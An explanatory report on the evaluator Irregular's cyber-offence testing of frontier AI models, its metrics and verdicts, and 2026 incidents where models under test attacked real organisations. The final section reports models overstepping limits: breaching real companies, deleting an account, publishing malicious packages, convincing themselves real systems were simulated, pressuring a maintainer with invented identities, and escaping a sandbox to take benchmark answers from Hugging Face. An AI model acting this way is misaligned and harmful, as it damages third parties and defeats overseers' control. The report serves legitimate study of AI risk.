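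Even those comparisons need care, because products change and flaws become public. Irregular says that results are comparable only when models run on the same snapshot of the suite at the same time. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had to escape from a restricted environment for running code. It noticed that the environment's developers had added a bug fix to their public code 55 minutes before the test began, worked out that the installed version still had the flaw, and captured the flag about four hours into the test. The hacking was impressive, but a model tested a day earlier would not have had the clue. The suite also includes some older product versions with known flaws, which Irregular marks separately because they test exploiting flaws more than finding them.

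Irregular reports FrontierCyber results for the best-performing harness, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. This is a sensible way to look for the limits of a model's ability, but a model tested with more harnesses has more chances to do well.

### Success rates and expected cost

An attacker who can try again cheaply may need only one success, so an average success rate of 1% may understate a model's ability. In December 2025, Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposed a second measure, expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones.

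The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Take this invented example, in which each model gets 100 runs:

| | Cost per run | Successes | Total cost | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $20 | 40 | $2,000 | $50 |
| Model B | $2 | 10 | $200 | $20 |

Model A succeeds four times as often, but Model B costs less than half as much per success. A criminal attacking thousands of small companies would prefer B, while a spy with one chance to enter a closely watched network would prefer A, because a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

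Irregular has published two real examples. A model solved a cryptographic challenge in 1.7% of runs, at an expected cost of $224 per success. It solved a challenge involving movement through a network in 4.16% of runs, at an expected $965 per success. The company argues that evaluators should treat challenges like these as practically solved.

These cost estimates are uncertain. The published figures are consistent with one success in 59 runs for the first challenge and one in 24 for the second, though Irregular doesn't state the counts. If the first figure does come from a single success, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.04% to 9%. At $3.81 per run, the expected cost could then be from about $40 to $9,000. Prices for using models also fall over time, and an attacker's costs may differ from a tester's. When a model never succeeds, the expected cost can't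 be calculated, so Irregular recommends reporting how much the tester spent before stopping.

Irregular has since used expected cost to compare models. In *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it found that GPT-5.5 solved more scenarios than GPT-5.4 at a lower cost per success. Other researchers also want evaluators to count costs. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) object that security evaluations commonly measure peak attacking ability under generous budgets.

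### Why a score is a lower bound

A test's budget may also be too small to show a model's peak ability. Every run has a limit on turns, time, money or tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Until late 2025 the limit rarely changed the result, because models got stuck early and extra budget didn't help.

Irregular and the UK's AISI then tested models from November 2025 and earlier with much larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. They reported in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

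In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, or about five points per doubling. A lab that saw only the 5% figure could easily misjudge how close the model was to a dangerous threshold.

GPT-5.2 Thinking needed about 420 turns to solve Spell Bound, so it would have failed under a 100-turn limit. Irregular's 1.7% result on a cryptographic challenge came from runs with a 100-turn limit, and the model might have done better with more turns.

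If a model's success rate is still rising when the test stops, its score is a lower bound, as AISI points out in later work. A better harness could also raise the score. But the bound applies only to the test conditions, and a model could do worse against a real company with alert defenders, since the tester lets it start again after every failure.

Longer runs can be affordable individually, but a whole suite of them is expensive. Irregular's 1,000-turn runs cost less than $1 on average for easier challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few. At $20 a run, testing one model on 197 challenges 30 times each would cost about $118,000. AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a limit by plotting the cost per success at different budgets. This cost falls at first as more runs succeed, then rises as the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong.

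The joint study covered only cyber tasks, and AISI says the samples were too small to estimate exact success rates. The study also couldn't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

### What an outsider can check

Except for Spell Bound, Irregular does not publish its Atomic Tasks and CyScenarioBench challenges, only overall results. If it did, the solutions could end up in the training data of future models, and the tests would stop measuring skill. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic still use the suites to assess their own models.

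An outsider can check the difficulty scales quite thoroughly. The SOLVE specification is public, as are the code and basic statistics for the DownUnderCTF challenges, so anyone can score the same 16 challenges and compare results. Anyone can also score MITRE's re-enactment with the SOLVE+ template. For FrontierCyber, outsiders can read the design and buy or download many of the same products. Irregular reports the flaws it finds to the manufacturers, and once they publish fixes, researchers may be able to confirm some of the findings.

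The results themselves are much harder to verify. Readers don't know how many runs a percentage is based on, which challenges a model failed, or whether the challenges Irregular calls hard really are. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports Irregular's tests of an open-weight model that anyone can download, but outsiders can't repeat those tests because they don't have the challenges. Irregular could at least publish the number of runs without giving away any solutions.

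### From a score to a statement about risk

In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (March 2025), Irregular suggests determining a model's capability level by plotting its success rate at each level of difficulty and finding where the line falls below a chosen threshold, for example 10%.

A model's capability level can depend heavily on the success rate chosen as the threshold. Suppose a model solves 95% of challenges at level 3, 40% at level 5, 14% at level 7 and 2% at level 9. Its capability level is about 7.7 with a 10% threshold, which corresponds to an expert researcher, and about 4.6 with a 50% threshold, which corresponds to an experienced one.

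The 10% threshold also fits poorly with Irregular's later argument about cost. By that argument, a challenge that a model solves 1.7% of the time for $224 is practically solved, but a lab that relied only on the capability level would miss it because the success rate is well below the threshold.

With SOLVE+, Irregular also suggests treating the score as a measure of how much help a model gives its user, because the score estimates difficulty for a person. On this reading, a model that completes an expert-level step gives expert-level ability to whoever runs it. This assumes that people and models find the same things hard, and the company has said that they may not. In Spell Bound, the part that looks harder to a person took the model 21 turns, while the engineering took 400.

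The last stage is threat modelling, in which analysts work out what an attacker would need to cause a particular kind of harm. Each threat may have several sets of minimum requirements, and a model poses the threat if it meets any one set. Irregular's example is an AI agent that attacks large company networks by itself. A model that can only write deceptive emails doesn't pose that threat, but the risk is much greater if it also has basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving between machines. Irregular recommends fitting threat models to each client's priorities, so two labs could get identical scores for their models and reach different conclusions about the danger.

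## What the tests found and how the labs used the results

Between February 2025 and September 2026, Irregular's published assessments of the labs' models went from reassuring to worrying. In early 2025 the company found that the best models could not solve its hard challenges. By September 2026 it was writing that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". OpenAI usually reached the more alarming view before Irregular did.

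### 2025: good ideas, poor follow-through

The earliest test result in Irregular's list of publications is for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. The two companies had worked together before that. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* mentions joint assessments of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5, both models from 2024.

In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that it had developed a series of realistic challenges with unnamed "expert partners". Irregular, then still called Pattern Labs, announced that the phrase referred to it. The firm added that it had found the model "responsibly secure" and gave no scores of its own. That conclusion was odd, because the tests measured how well the model could attack other systems, which is little evidence of whether the model itself is secure.

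In April 2025 Pattern Labs assessed OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The models sometimes planned well, for example by compiling a target's source code to make a practice copy. At other times they found a key piece of information and then ignored it. Neither solved a hard challenge, and the company concluded that they did not pose a significant risk as offensive tools.

OpenAI's own tests supported the same conclusion. The company gave o3 and o4-mini more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges and counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded within 12 attempts. The o3 model solved 89% of the high-school challenges, 68% of the college ones and 59% of the professional ones, while o4-mini solved 80%, 55% and 41%. OpenAI also built a simulated network like that of a small online shop, and neither model could break through it without being given part of the solution code. OpenAI rated both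 models below High for hacking.

Anthropic released the Claude 4 models next, and Pattern Labs ran them on 48 challenges. Claude Opus 4 solved 31 and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 25. Irregular also compared them with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on individual tasks:

- On one website, the cookie that identified a logged-in user was just a number from 0 to 999. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never noticed. Sonnet 4 sometimes got there after trying a list of common attacks, and Opus 4 worked it out by reading the code.
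- Another website had a flaw that exposed a PDF file containing the flag. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in less than 1% of attempts, and Opus 4 in well over half.

Small setbacks could still lead the new models to abandon what they were doing. Sonnet 4 once tried to save a script in a folder that did not exist. It created the folder, but then started on a different plan without going back to the script.

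Anthropic put the detailed results in its model card and published a summary, *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), under a joint byline with Pattern Labs. Five months earlier, the firm had been an unnamed partner.

Irregular's main finding on GPT-5, in August 2025, was again a lack of follow-through. The model identified the right approach and then dropped it, sometimes because it rated the approach unlikely to work. Irregular judged that GPT-5 "still falls short of being a dependable offensive security tool". OpenAI's GPT-5 system card covers the firm's work in about four pages. OpenAI did not treat any model as High for hacking until February 2026, so its assessment of GPT-5 also agreed with Irregular's.

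Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation*, from September 2025, describes the same weakness. On some challenges, the model found several possible solutions, including correct ones, and never tried them. Irregular concluded that the model would give only "limited help" to a moderately skilled attacker. Anthropic's system card for the model has a separate subsection on Irregular's challenges, among the tests Anthropic ran for its Responsible Scaling Policy.

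According to Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight*, Anthropic also used SOLVE, Irregular's difficulty scale, to grade its tests of Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025.

### Google DeepMind: 50 challenges and few published verdicts

Google DeepMind used challenges from the firm, but its own researchers ran the tests and wrote the conclusions. In March 2025, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) named Pattern Labs as the source of all 50 challenges in their benchmark in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, and thanked Lahav, Nevo and two others at the firm for access to its platform and library.

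They wanted to know which parts of an attack AI would make easier. They studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing and ransomware, and looked for the stages that took attackers the most effort. Then they picked challenges from Pattern Labs' private collection to test the skills those stages require.

The model under test was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges:

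| Difficulty | Solved |
|---|---|
| Strawman (a check that the model can follow instructions) | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | 1 of 12 |

Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could not give attackers any breakthrough ability. That was probably right for the model as tested, but it could issue only 30 commands per challenge, while Irregular later allowed 1,000. Many of the failures came from simple mistakes in command syntax, which the model would have had more chances to correct with a higher limit.

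The paper shows that the relationship began by March 2025, at least 18 months before Nevo told Globes that Google had become a client during the past year. The firm's later work for Google is much less clear. Its list of publications up to December 2025 includes joint work with Anthropic and OpenAI but no assessment of a Gemini model. Google was also less open than the other two about its testers. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, a commenter on the AI newsletter thezvi complained that it had not named the outside organisations that tested the model.

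In July 2026, Irregular compared another model's results with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it has tested at least one later Gemini model. The comparison does not show that Google commissioned the test, because anyone could buy access to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Winter 2025–26: strong on single tasks, unable to finish an operation

In December 2025 Irregular published a chart of how the best available models had performed on its Atomic Tasks over 18 months. Success on the hard tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025, then rose to about 60% by late autumn. Scores on Cybench, a public benchmark, rose similarly, from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Irregular had also improved its harnesses during that time, and it credited the rise to better models, training data and tools.

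The same month, Irregular tested GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI's coding model. The model did well on individual tasks, apart from evasion, but completed no scenario. Irregular concluded that the main risk was help with individual tasks, but said the model might do better with a different harness.

In early 2026, Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex with a different harness, OpenAI's Codex software. It used the highest reasoning setting and allowed web search and up to 1,000 tool calls per run. The model scored 86% on network attacks, 72% on vulnerability research and 53% on evasion, and again completed no scenario. Irregular called it "materially similar" to the GPT-5.2 models. Because the harness and the model had both changed, either might have caused the lower score on vulnerability research.

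OpenAI took a more serious view. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking, the first model it had treated that way. In its post on the model, Irregular described High as "a conservative deployment posture" that early warning signs could trigger, and noted as context that the model had completed none of the scenarios.

The note fairly described how OpenAI applied the rating, since a lab may add safeguards before it is sure it needs them. It was also convenient for OpenAI, which had a model with a worrying rating to sell. Irregular repeated the note almost word for word in its next two assessments, although the evidence had changed.

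GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, was the first model to complete some of the scenarios in Irregular's published tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* does not say how many, so its most important result can't be compared with later ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High hacking ability.

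### Spring 2026: GPT-5.5 and the British result

Irregular published its assessment of GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, the day OpenAI released the model. The model solved every Atomic challenge and completed more scenarios than GPT-5.4, though Irregular again gave no count. On some tasks it used specialised knowledge that Irregular thought most expert attackers would lack. The company had previously said that new models mainly helped moderately skilled attackers, but it now said that they helped novices too.

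Irregular also wrote that GPT-5.5 might remove some of the bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. In the same post, it said that signs of this ability could trigger a High rating. So by April the firm's evidence supported OpenAI's rating, though the firm still called the rating conservative.

The assessment included Irregular's usual closing statement that the results measured "assisted reasoning" and not real-world attacks. That statement was out of date, because GPT-5.5 was completing whole scenarios without help. It had made sense for GPT-5.3-Codex, which could solve individual problems but needed a person to connect them.

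The UK's AI Security Institute also tested GPT-5.5 and published a clearer result. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It was the second model to complete it, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 failed a separate test that simulated an industrial control system.

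AISI and Irregular broadly agreed that GPT-5.5 could carry out a whole attack alone, but not reliably. AISI's result is more informative, however, because it includes the number of steps and attempts.

### Summer and autumn 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5.6 Sol was the first OpenAI model for which Irregular published scenario scores in full. In June 2026 Irregular reported that the model solved 7 of 11 scenarios and that its average success rate across attempts was 28%. That average includes the four unsolved scenarios, so if every scenario had the same number of attempts, Sol succeeded about 44% of the time on the seven it solved.

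It was also the first model with published results on FrontierCyber, the suite of real products with no planted flaws. Among the 19 challenges it solved were two that revealed serious unknown flaws:

- In a widely used database, Sol found a way for someone with a read-only account to run commands on the server. Irregular estimated that finding and exploiting the flaw would take an experienced person several days.
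- On several current phones from a major manufacturer, it found that a malicious app could read, change or delete files belonging to other apps.

Irregular called Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, which had also found the most severe of the flaws. GPT-5.5 was already on sale, so the public had access to a dangerous ability at least two months before Irregular described it. Irregular's April assessment of GPT-5.5 covered only Atomic Tasks and CyScenarioBench, neither of which tests whether a model can find unknown flaws in real products.

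Irregular found that Sol had abilities "relevant to offensive cyber misuse" but clear limits against hardened targets. OpenAI cited the same limits as its reason for rating the model below Critical.

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for Sol on the same set. It also solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. Its average success rate on the scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Its successful runs also cost substantially less than Sol's, assuming the same price per token for both models.

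The table gives Irregular's published averages for the OpenAI models. The last three columns are the areas of the Atomic Tasks.

| Model | Scenarios | Network attacks | Vulnerability research | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | None completed | 79% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | None completed | 86% | 72% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | Some completed, number not published | 100% | 92% | 54% |
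| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | 7 of 11, 28% on average | 98% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (September) | 27% on average | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10, 59% on average | 100% | 100% | 52% |

The two rows for Sol give a rough idea of the uncertainty. Sol scored four to six points lower on the Atomic Tasks in September than in June, so differences of that size between models mean little. But its FrontierCyber score rose from 19 of 197 to 34 of 226, which Irregular did not explain. The new challenges may have been easier for Sol, or the testers may have found a better harness.

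Evasion scores have barely improved. Every model since December 2025 has scored about 50%, while scores in the other two areas have reached 100%. This supports Irregular's repeated warning that the models would struggle against a company watching for intruders. Google DeepMind found the opposite in March 2025, when Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on challenges that involved avoiding detection. Rodriguez and colleagues suggested that those challenges depended less on typing long sequences of commands without mistakes. Later models have mostly overcome their difficulty with such sequences, which would explain why evasion is no longer their strongest area.

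The FrontierCyber results also cast doubt on the suite's difficulty labels. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, so the labels may be accurate at the extremes, but a model's progress from Medium to Hard is weak evidence that its hacking ability has improved.

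Irregular and its client, OpenAI, differed most over Astra. Irregular wrote that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI had rated Astra Critical after expert-led tests in which the model broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

The two findings are compatible. Irregular had switched off the sandbox that confines a web page, one of the browser's main defences, so the flaw Astra found would not have been enough for a full attack on an ordinary computer. OpenAI's experts ran a harder test by leaving the sandbox on, and Astra escaped it. A reader who had only Irregular's report would have underestimated the model.

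For OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the clearest outside result is again AISI's, from the Zero Energy test.

By then, Irregular's role in Anthropic's published testing had become less visible. Anthropic still called Irregular one of its third-party evaluation partners in July 2026, but its September summary of the hacking tests for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 named ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, none of which is an Irregular suite.

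### Meta, and a model with no client behind it

Meta became a client in 2026. Irregular announced the partnership and its first result in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Muse Spark solved four of the six hardest Atomic challenges at least once but completed no scenarios. Irregular agreed with Meta that the model could not carry out the attacks described in Meta's risk framework, and added that Muse Spark "does not materially alter the cyber threat landscape".

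In its own report, Meta rated the remaining risk from Muse Spark as acceptable. It was more worried about chemical and biological weapons, where it thought the model probably reached Meta's "high risk" category before safeguards.

The next version, Muse Spark 1.1, completed one scenario and scored 75% or more on the Atomic challenges it solved. Irregular's *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, published on 9 July 2026, reached the same conclusion about the threat landscape. This was reasonable, because Sol had solved seven scenarios two weeks earlier, so an attacker had little reason to choose the weaker model.

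But a verdict of this kind depends on what else is available. It means that the model adds little to the existing danger, so as stronger models come out, a lab could receive the same verdict for a model that would have been alarming a year earlier.

A week later Irregular published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model with 750 billion parameters, which Irregular ran on its own machines. It highlighted three Atomic challenges that the model had solved and reported no success on either of the other suites. Overall, Irregular judged the model about as capable as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, though less reliable.

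Irregular named no client for its test of GLM-5.2, which makes the report a useful comparison with those on clients' models. The tone is much the same. Irregular praised the model's technical depth, described its failures plainly and did not exaggerate the danger, though it might have been tempted to because a model without a lab's filters is harder to control.

Irregular also wrote in the report that GPT-5.2 had done better than GLM-5.2 from end to end on CyScenarioBench, which raises a question about its earlier results. In December it had reported that GPT-5.2-Codex completed no scenarios, and in its next assessment it had called GPT-5.3-Codex, which also completed none, similar to both GPT-5.2 models. GPT-5.2 may have made more partial progress, or Irregular may have tested it again with more time or better tools. If Irregular did test it again, its original assessment was too low, and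 it has not published the new figure.

### The search for an unwelcome verdict

Irregular did not find a client's model more dangerous than the lab had said, or advise against a release, in any of these assessments. Where it and a lab differed, over GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, Irregular gave the milder account.

The verdict on Astra comes closest to being unwelcome, because most companies don't want a product described as posing "meaningful risk to real-world systems." But OpenAI had already declared the model Critical and restricted its most advanced functions. A high hacking score also isn't entirely bad news for OpenAI, which offers less restricted versions of its models to security professionals who want a model that can find flaws.

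Irregular has published one finding that reflects badly on the labs' products in general. In its March 2026 study *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, AI agents doing routine office work in a simulated company sometimes took offensive actions that nobody had asked for, such as getting around access controls. Irregular's summary described the models only as "standard frontier LLMs", so it didn't tie the result to any particular client.

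At least for 2025, the lack of unwelcome verdicts has an innocent explanation, because the models were poor hackers. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's own tests confirmed this, and an evaluator with no ties to the labs would probably have reached similar conclusions. The explanation is weaker for 2026, when the models had become dangerous enough for an evaluator to have unwelcome findings, and OpenAI's own conclusions were harsher than Irregular's.

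Irregular may also deliver its harshest findings in private. A lab could respond to an early warning by adding safeguards, and the published assessment would then describe a problem the lab had already dealt with. This is hard to rule out because the labs control what Irregular may publish.

The public record contains no case of a lab changing or delaying a release because of an Irregular verdict. The best candidate is Astra. In August OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and it later delayed parts of the release. OpenAI attributed the delay to the need for stronger protections and said it had already paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI based Astra's Critical rating on public and private benchmarks and expert assessments. The private benchmarks may have included Irregular's suites, but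 OpenAI did not name them.

Irregular's assessments don't include the dates of access, the findings it gave the lab before release, or any changes the lab made in response. SecureBio's dated account of its work on GPT-6.2 Astra is an example of better evidence.

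## How models reached real systems from the firm's test environment

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each confirmed that models taking Irregular's tests had broken into the systems of real organisations. The test environment was accidentally connected to the public internet, and in a few runs models reached real companies through that connection and attacked them as if they were part of the exercise.

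### How the exercise spilled over

Anthropic has published the most detailed account. Four things came together in it:

1. Anthropic told its Claude models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access.
2. A misconfiguration left internet access open on machines that the models used or attacked.
3. The prompt did not list the systems that a model was allowed to attack, or limit where it could look for the flag.
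4. In one scenario, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website.

The false statement about the internet made the open connection more dangerous. A model that knows it is online has reason to check who owns a website before attacking it, but a model told that it has no outside connection can conclude that everything it reaches belongs to the exercise. Anthropic concluded in July that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

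Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company noticed it until July. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says some realistic tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. This helps explain how such a misunderstanding could arise. The company now plans to agree on the setup of each challenge more clearly with its clients.

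The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company reach sensitive data in a production database. Irregular says its engineers normally check that an invented company name does not match an existing company or website, but this website was little known and they missed it. They gave the model the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network, but did not tell it that everything else was off limits.

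According to Irregular, the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's first count is consistent with that rate, finding incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. But Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a typical release, so an event this rare can still happen several times a year. The incidents were hard to spot in the logs because a model attacking a real company looks much like one doing its assigned task.

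### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic reported three incidents in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, added a fourth. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | Runs | Harm to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took administrator control of a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | Used up its token budget |
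| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Copied a company's user data and, in the run Anthropic studied most closely, deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding (in that run) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's live database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's systems, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script | Recognised a real company and stopped |

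Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic examined in detail, it attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company, whose application had 433 users. It downloaded their email addresses and read some of their chats. In all four runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

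Mythos 5 learned from a document in the exercise that the target's staff would install a certain software package. No package by that name existed on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, so the model decided to publish a malicious one. It spent most of the session trying to get an account on the registry, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Early in the run it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated.

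PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies that routinely examine new packages. One company leaked its credentials in the process, and the model used them to enter the company's database. The model was preparing a second package when time ran out.

The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target partway through because the machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. The model looked for the machine, reached the public internet, and tested at length whether that internet was real. It decided it was inside a sealed replica, scanned about 9,000 addresses, and assumed the systems it found were other competitors' targets. It stopped only after breaking into one of them and finding the name of a company it recognised as real.

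The early version of Opus 4.6 broke its target by creating a conflict between two network addresses. It tried to quit the task, but the quit command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. It tried to quit seven more times. Between attempts, it looked for another way to get the flag and found a machine owned by an unrelated party. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the others, partly because the model had tried to quit.

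### What OpenAI, Meta and Google have said

The OpenAI case closely resembles the Opus 4.7 incident. OpenAI's models had also been told they had no internet access, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. According to OpenAI, the model mistook the real website for part of the simulation, exploited what appeared to be a basic weakness, and then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data when OpenAI published its account in August, but the audit was still under way. OpenAI did not name the models involved.

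A Meta spokesperson said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had let one of Meta's models onto the internet, where it exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems (Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). The only detail about damage comes from an unnamed source in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, which reports that Muse Spark 1.1 changed the other company's internal systems.

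Google's case dates from May 2026 and involved three companies. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that Gemini had used public information and guessed credentials to enter three websites that it took to be within the scope of the test, and had stopped each time it recognised that the company was real. In two cases it had found credentials in a public repository, and in the third it guessed passwords until one worked.

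Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini took no information from the three companies. Adkins gave this as the reason Google had not disclosed the case earlier, saying that "the model acted appropriately". That is generous, because Gemini had already entered the companies' systems. Stopping is still better than what Opus 4.7 did, but Google's statement does not show how reliably Gemini would stop if this happened again.

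### One scenario or several

Irregular writes that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that the other labs' disclosures all concern the issue Anthropic first reported. Anthropic wrote in July that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. In September it added that the fourth incident came from a different challenge in the same environment.

The details support Anthropic. The four challenges had different targets, and the models got online in different ways. Opus 4.7's machine had direct internet access. Mythos 5 got access with credentials it found inside the exercise. The research model got online through the machines it was attacking, and the early Opus 4.6 later turned out to have done the same. The name collision explains only the Opus 4.7 incident.

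Irregular's claim is more plausible if it refers only to the name collision. Its statement focuses on that incident, which it says models from several clients ran into. OpenAI's description and the press reports about Google fit the same scenario. Irregular also mentions a model that reached a second website with a similar name and found publicly posted credentials there, which resembles part of Google's account. But the statement also refers to "a few interactions with our evaluation environments", in the plural.

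Most likely, one shared environment had several openings to the internet, and Irregular's summary describes only the best-known scenario. Neither company explains the difference between their accounts. It matters for judging Irregular because a single badly chosen name is a small oversight, while open connections in at least four challenges suggest that nobody was properly checking whether the environment was sealed.

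### An open door, deliberate access and an escape

Two other incidents came to light in the same weeks, and they are easy to confuse with Irregular's.

| Incident | Internet access | How the models got online |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's environment | Open by mistake | Used a connection that already existed |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open on purpose | Used the access AISI had given them |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Blocked, except for installing software packages | Exploited an unknown flaw to break out |

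AISI disclosed its incident in August. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, models took 19 actions against real people or organisations without the testers' authorisation. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

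In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm and stressed that no model had escaped from its test environment.

The AISI case also weakens the idea that the false statement about internet access fully explains Mythos 5's behaviour at Irregular. At AISI the model was given internet access and still attacked outsiders. AISI's prompt named the networks the models could attack and several systems they could not, but it didn't say how they could use the internet. In some runs an error in the prompt also led the model to conclude that the task had no solution within its scope. AISI doesn't think this is the whole explanation, because models misbehaved in some runs where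 they had everything they needed.

At OpenAI, models did break out. OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym on its own network, and the models could reach the outside only through a service that supplied software packages. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models used substantial computing power looking for a way onto the internet. They broke into the package service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and broke into its production database to get them. According to Fortune, OpenAI's researchers later found that the models had used an internal message board to help each other.

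An escape requires far more skill and persistence than using an open connection, so the Hugging Face case is better evidence of what models can do. But the skill involved isn't always a good guide to the harm done, since Opus 4.7 deleted a real person's account using only basic techniques.

The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that Muse Spark 1.1 had "gained unauthorized internet access" and questioned whether Meta's own containment was adequate. Meta says that the model did not escape from a sandbox, and the environment with the open connection was Irregular's, not Meta's.

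### The dispute over cause

Irregular does not believe that the name-collision incident reveals "anything particularly notable about the capabilities or behavior of any specific AI model". It says the real website lacked common security measures, so most frontier models could break into it easily.

That is a good argument about capabilities, but it doesn't address behaviour, meaning whether a model should have attacked the site at all and how it responded to signs that the site was real. Irregular offers no evidence on this. As with GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, Irregular's account of a client's model is milder than the client's own.

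*Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes critics of AISI who made a stronger version of the same case. They doubted that AISI's incident showed "rogue" AI and argued that evaluators who tell a model to hack should not be surprised when it hacks something real.

In July Anthropic largely agreed with this view of its own incidents. It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", and suggested that Claude's belief in a simulation had arguably been reasonable. In September it changed its mind. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer wants:

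- Biased reasoning: the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.
- Recklessness: the model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

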